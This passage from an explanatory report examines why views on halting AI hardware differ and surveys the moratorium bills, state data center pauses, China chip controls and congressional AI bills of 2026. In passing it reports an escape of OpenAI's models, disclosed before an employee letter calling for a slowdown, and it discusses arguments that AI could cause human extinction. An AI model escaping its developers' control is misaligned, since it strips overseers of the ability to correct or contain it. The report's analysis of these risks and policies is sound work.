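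The letter was also easier to sign than the 2023 call for a pause, because it asked only for preparations. thezvi praised it for avoiding the word "pause" and not spelling out the danger of extinction, which let more people sign. Part of the apparent growth in support may be due to the milder request.

New evidence of danger could explain the rest. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman said the escape of OpenAI's models, disclosed a week before the letter, raised long-term questions about the pace of AI. But Metz and Ghaffary report that Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work, so the incident cannot have caused that statement.

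An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers could ask company employees anonymously whether they support a slowdown, tell a random half of them how many colleagues agree, and later ask everyone whether they would say so publicly. If those who learned the number were much more willing than the rest, the fear of standing alone would be a large part of the explanation.

In 2025, Elmore predicted that effective altruists would change their minds because a pause had become more popular, rather than because she had beaten them in argument. Public support alone does not seem to have been enough, since most Americans already wanted to slow AI down in 2023 and company leaders waited three more years. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* offers a possible reason: the safety movement deliberately worked behind closed doors with researchers, executives and policymakers. People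 in such a small circle may care more about one another's opinions than about polls.

### Identity and selection

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio describes how he had overlooked the danger himself. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he kept "looking the other way" and continued to feel good about his work. He writes that most people want to believe they are doing something good, and that it is painful to consider that your life's work might be destructive.

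Bengio's account supports Grace's suspicion that some opposition has little to do with pay. It also includes an ordinary factual mistake, since he had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and he signed the pause letter within months. If protecting one's identity were the main obstacle, researchers with the longest careers would probably change their minds last. Bengio had worked on AI since 1986 and was among the first prominent researchers to change his mind, though one person's story proves little about the rest.

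Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have become used to a level of risk that would horrify other engineers. They write that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei once estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25%, which is at least 10,000 times higher. As a precedent, they cite anesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's because it looked low compared with the other dangers of surgery.

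The comparison with bridges overlooks that a bridge doesn't get built if its engineers refuse, whereas Amodei believes that somebody else would build powerful AI without Anthropic. He therefore sees a choice between the risk of building it and the risk of leaving it to others. If the theory about habit is right, engineers who moved into AI from aviation or nuclear power should be more alarmed than colleagues with a background only in software. A survey of these engineers could test this.

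Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives never felt the danger they talked about. Before co-founding OpenAI, Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody picturing the deaths of friends and family would talk like that. If they are right, a frightening event should change more minds than an argument. Reading about the risk had no clear effect on experts in Field's experiment, whereas a large shift among company leaders followed the escape of OpenAI's models. However, the escape also gave those leaders new information about what AI could do, and they may have been responding to that.

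Their last explanation is a selection effect. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, so the founders are those who found a way to convince themselves that things would be fine.

Critics of a halt can accept that optimists choose to build AI and still think the optimists are right. People who fear AI are also more likely to take up safety research, so selection affects pessimists too. A study could separate selection from the effects of the job by asking students for their views before they choose a career and again a few years later. Selection would explain much of the difference in views if future AI developers were already hopeful as students, but pay or company culture would be more likely causes if they became hopeful only after a company hired them.

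### Explanations that favor the technologists

The simplest rival explanation is that technologists know more. Engineers who understand how chip factories work may see drawbacks that campaigners miss. If so, retired chip engineers should oppose a hardware halt as strongly as working ones, whereas they should oppose it less strongly if income explains the opposition. No survey has compared the two groups.

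Hands-on experience with AI has been a mixed guide to its danger. In 2022, a machine learning practitioner commented on Astral Codex Ten that talk of powerful AI was hard to take seriously when a single text entry in a column of numbers could make a model collapse. Another commenter doubted that human-like AI was even 100 to 300 years away and compared GPT to a complicated search engine that failed on unfamiliar mathematics. Language models now solve very hard mathematical problems, so knowing the weaknesses of 2022's models was a poor guide to the future.

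Some technologists have studied the argument that AI is extremely dangerous and find it weak. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Ben Goertzel has known the argument since at least 2000, when Yudkowsky visited his AI company to try to persuade the staff to stop or at least think hard about safety. He still disagrees with it in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, so unfamiliarity cannot explain his view.

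All four men have built AI for a living, so a proponent might attribute their views to self-interest. That explanation is harder to apply to Cal Newport, a computer science professor. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI. As his title suggests, he does not defend the companies, but he also does not believe in the danger that a hardware halt is meant to prevent.

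One reader of Elmore's 2025 post thought the whole dispute depended on a few uncertain quantities: how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research people can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement was much deeper. A survey could help show who is right, because if the reader is, people who give the same estimates should support the same policies wherever they work.

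Proponents also have incentives. Elmore says she lost a job and a community that was "kind of my extended family" because of her campaign. Anyone who has lost that much has a strong reason to believe that the people left behind are compromised. Her post was also an appeal for donations, with a goal of $1 million for 2026. The kind of reasoning she applies to AI safety researchers therefore applies to her too, though none of this makes her wrong.

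Blaming bias also lets a movement avoid asking whether it is putting people off. Some of Elmore's readers said they shared her concerns but felt attacked, and one complained that she treated a supporter of her strategy as an enemy. Another thought her bluntness attracted people who were tired of the community's polite norms. Both sides tend to believe that saying what they think is also good tactics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* observes that moderates and Yudkowsky's institute each sincerely hold their position, and that each "coincidentally" thinks its message is better public relations.

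### Why a motive does not settle an argument

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show whether the belief is true, even if the explanation is correct. Nvidia would lose a lot of money in a hardware halt, which gives it a reason to say that a halt would harm medical research, but its motive doesn't affect whether hospitals would run short of accelerators. Similarly, whether China would move ahead, as Warner warns, depends on how many chips China can make, and Sanders's point about campaign money has no bearing on that number.

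Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for something, such as a company's private estimate of how dangerous its unreleased models are. It then makes sense to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, but people disagree about which statements those are. Newport reports that several Anthropic employees said publicly in 2026 that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. That looks like a statement against their interests. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, would probably disagree. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* reports that he finds it suspicious that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. He thinks that once the public accepts superintelligence as inevitable, it stops asking whether anyone should build it and leaves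 the decision to a small group of technologists.

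## Which limits on hardware governments have adopted or rejected

No government seems to have limited chip production in order to slow AI. In the United States, states and cities have delayed data centers, mainly to protect electricity customers and water supplies, and the federal government has limited sales of AI chips to China to stay ahead of a rival. One bill in Congress would go much further than these measures, partly for the reasons that proponents of a hardware halt give.

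### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24. The Senate version would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center in the United States, including projects already under way. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", an undefined phrase. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks that can each take at least 20 kilowatts, whatever their use. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 20 megawatts would run about 14,000 of them, a seventh of the number Aguirre would allow a single AI system.

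The bill's ban on upgrading data centers may matter as much as its ban on building them. The bill counts equipment and server racks as part of a data center, so companies probably could not replace old accelerators with new ones. It would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, and of products that contain them, for AI data centers or large-scale AI work in any country without comparable laws, and probably no country has such laws. American chip designers would then have almost nowhere to sell new accelerators legally, so the bill could nearly halt production of these chips without closing any fabs.

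To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that meet eight requirements and expressly state that the moratorium is over. Only one requirement is about AI safety, and it would have federal officials approve AI products before release. Two others are about preventing job losses and sharing AI's wealth. The remaining five would apply to future data centers, which could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and would have to create union jobs and win the consent of local communities. Even if Congress cared only about catastrophic risk, it would have to meet the other seven requirements, most of which concern economic policy, before construction could resume.

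The bill's opening findings emphasize the dangers of AI, citing ten prominent people, six of whom expected it to replace workers. Another, Geoffrey Hinton, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. The findings also quote the 2023 pause letter and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. They barely mention electricity and do not mention water.

The sponsors' explanations vary in the same way. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) presents the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez cited AI's "existential harm" along with surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. André Carson, a cosponsor, spoke of household costs and jobs in *Carson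 Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Office of Rep. André Carson, 2026).

The House version had nine cosponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, Daly judged the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee at the end of August. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

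### State and local pauses

States have mostly used permits to slow construction, and their measures differ in size limits and in how they end.

| Measure | What it stops | Size limit | When it ends | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's bill | State and local permits | 20 megawatts or more | November 1, 2027 | Governor vetoed it in April |
| New York governor's order | Some state environmental permits | 50 megawatts or more | After a state study, in about a year | In force since July |
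| New York legislature's bill | State environmental permits | 20 megawatts or more | After one year | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Texas grid pause | Approval to draw power from the main grid | 75 megawatts or more | No fixed date; audit due December 10 | Apparently still in force |
| Texas permit pause | State environmental permits | No minimum reported | Ended in mid-November | Over, but the next governor has promised a new one |

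Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The bill would have paused permits while a 13-member council studied where data centers should go, according to her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). Mills favored a moratorium because of data centers' effects on electricity rates and the environment in other states. But she wanted lawmakers to exempt a $550 million project at a former mill in the town of Jay, which was expected to bring at least 100 permanent jobs (Office of the Governor of Maine, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The mill had accounted for about 22% of the town's tax base before it closed. The House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the 92 votes needed (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 828V*, 2026).

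New York became the first state to pause permitting for large data centers on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The pause will last until a study is finished, but the order sets no deadline for the study, and it exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as medical care and education, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order delays only certain environmental approvals and is not a general ban on construction.

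*Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul's reasons for New York's moratorium on new hyperscale data centers were utility bills, water and noise. Industry groups and unions objected. Hochul did not want to slow AI in general, and her office's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* also praises New York for leading the nation in AI development.

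The legislature had already passed its own bill, which Hochul must sign or veto by the end of the year. The bill would cover smaller sites than the order does but exempt projects already under construction. It would also make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need and any rise in energy prices they cause, according to The National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*.

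Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had spent about a decade attracting technology companies, told regulators on August 3 to audit every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the waiting projects had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and that only 28 of 377 companies had answered a state survey on their power and water use. The pause did not cover El Paso, which is on a separate grid, or data centers that generate their own power.

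The Data Center Coalition, which represents some of the largest technology companies, did not oppose the audit. It asked regulators to finish quickly and said a proper review could "showcase the good actors" in the industry. Companies can pass an audit, so the industry can accept one more easily than a moratorium.

On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. The agency still issued some, then resumed normal permitting two weeks after Abbott lost the election, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by November 28 that grid approvals had resumed, and for most projects a permit is of little use without a grid connection. Many people nonetheless took the return of permits to mean that Texas had lifted its whole freeze.

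In most states, at least one city or county had also moved to pause construction by August, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Seattle and New Orleans are among the cities with bans. But local governments can be easy to intimidate. Hill County approved Texas's first moratorium in May and repealed it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

Together, these measures will probably have little effect on how much computing power AI companies get. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) projects that American data centers will add 121 gigawatts of capacity between 2027 and 2030. A new Texas permit pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5% of that. If the pauses continued for another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and most of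 the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030.

The pauses have a small effect because only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy expects companies to build still needs approval. Slow construction will delay far more of that capacity than the pauses will. A complete hardware halt would have a much larger effect within two years.

### Chip controls aimed at China

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still use those chips by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. In early December, Congress was considering stricter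 controls as part of its annual defense bill.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to the chips entirely. One company's private forecast is thin evidence, but it supports the assumption behind a hardware halt that developers with fewer chips make slower progress, though it also suggests that they would keep making progress.

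The Sanders bill and the existing controls on China both rely on export bans, but they have very different aims. The China controls let American companies keep buying as many chips as they can afford. The Sanders bill would withhold chips from allies as well as rivals until they regulated AI, and would also stop construction at home. A politician who wants the United States to win the AI race can consistently support the China controls and oppose the Sanders bill.

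### The Trump administration's position

Roll Call's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* (2026) contrasted the bill Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had announced with a White House AI plan that backed the industry. Trump criticized Hochul's pause in July. In October, he suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend" to make data centers popular, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says 'Communities' Should Decide* (2026).

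After the midterms, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett reportedly said there was "plenty of room for data center growth to continue" and that communities should decide on data centers. Freedom Bunker could not find a recording, so it is uncertain whether he made the second remark. If he did, the administration has made some concession on where companies build but none on how much they build.

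The administration has been less accommodating about limits on AI itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan for slower development "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, for example through rules that only its largest companies can afford to follow. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. But safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), which suggests that Anthropic was trying to limit its own obligations more than to burden its competitors.

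### Why public sympathy has not produced a national halt

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Data centers were prominent in the campaign (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*). According to a Washington Post analysis cited in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their websites, most often in connection with data centers.

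This seems to conflict with the September poll in which voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. Many voters probably care much more about their electricity bill or a nearby building site than about AI itself. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Politicians therefore had good reason to promise something about data centers but little reason to promise a halt to AI.

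Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classified the public positions of 393 people who had won seats in Congress. It found that 62% supported regulating data centers or attaching conditions to them, while 16%, or 61 people, supported a ban or moratorium. Some of those 61 wanted only a state or local moratorium, so fewer supported a national one. Fifty-seven of the 61 will sit in the House, where a majority requires 218 votes. Only 3% of the winning Republicans supported a ban or moratorium.

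Because people oppose data centers for different reasons, politicians can satisfy many of them without a halt. Rystad Energy notes that most winning candidates campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. Virginia, for example, will require large users to sign 14-year contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt.

Governors are much more willing than members of Congress to support a pause on new data centers. Data Center Watch found that 12 of the 34 governors elected by early November backed a ban or moratorium, including one Republican, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect supported a ban or moratorium.

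A governor can often act alone. For example, Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, will probably extend Abbott's moratorium. Ending the industry's tax breaks is harder because it needs votes from a state Senate that Republicans still control, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). A governor also can't stop a company from building in the next state or a factory in Taiwan from making chips.

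Politicians can change their minds quickly, however. When four New Mexico lawmakers proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival". By December, the incoming governor had promised to order a pause on her first day, and lawmakers were discussing one that might last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, worried that new supporters of a pause who had helped bring in a huge data center would weaken the rules that followed.

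Campaign money explains less about these decisions than Sanders suggests. Elon Musk said he had spent $158 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups generally did poorly, while groups that favored AI safety did well. Hinojosa accused Abbott of taking millions from data center executives, but Abbott ordered two pauses when voters grew angry. Money may have more influence over the details of bills, which few voters follow.

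The financial markets may be a stronger deterrent. Freedom Bunker reported that two days after the election, the Nasdaq fell more than 5% by midday on fears that Democratic victories would bring moratoriums. A drop like that hurts anyone with savings in technology stocks. A national halt to chip production would threaten technology companies' earnings much more directly than a delay in state permits would.

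Competition with China also matters more at the national level. A town that rejects a data center can assume that another American town will accept it, so Warner's objection hardly applies to its decision. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) warned that a national movement against data centers could slow America in the race for AI supremacy.

Even if both houses of Congress passed a moratorium, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would require two-thirds of each house. In Maine, an attempt to override a veto failed even though the moratorium's supporters had a majority in the state House.

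### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress who want to act on AI can choose measures milder than hardware limits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. None of the provisions Transformer describes would limit chips or data centers.

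Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement similar to the safety requirement in the Sanders bill, but it would not limit how many data centers companies could build while waiting for approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It is the only one of the three that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The draft is closer to what proponents of a hardware halt want than any of the state pauses are, because its purpose is to control AI rather than the side effects of data centers. Regulators would need a way to measure capabilities,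 though, and might use compute as a substitute. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be about four times as large by then.
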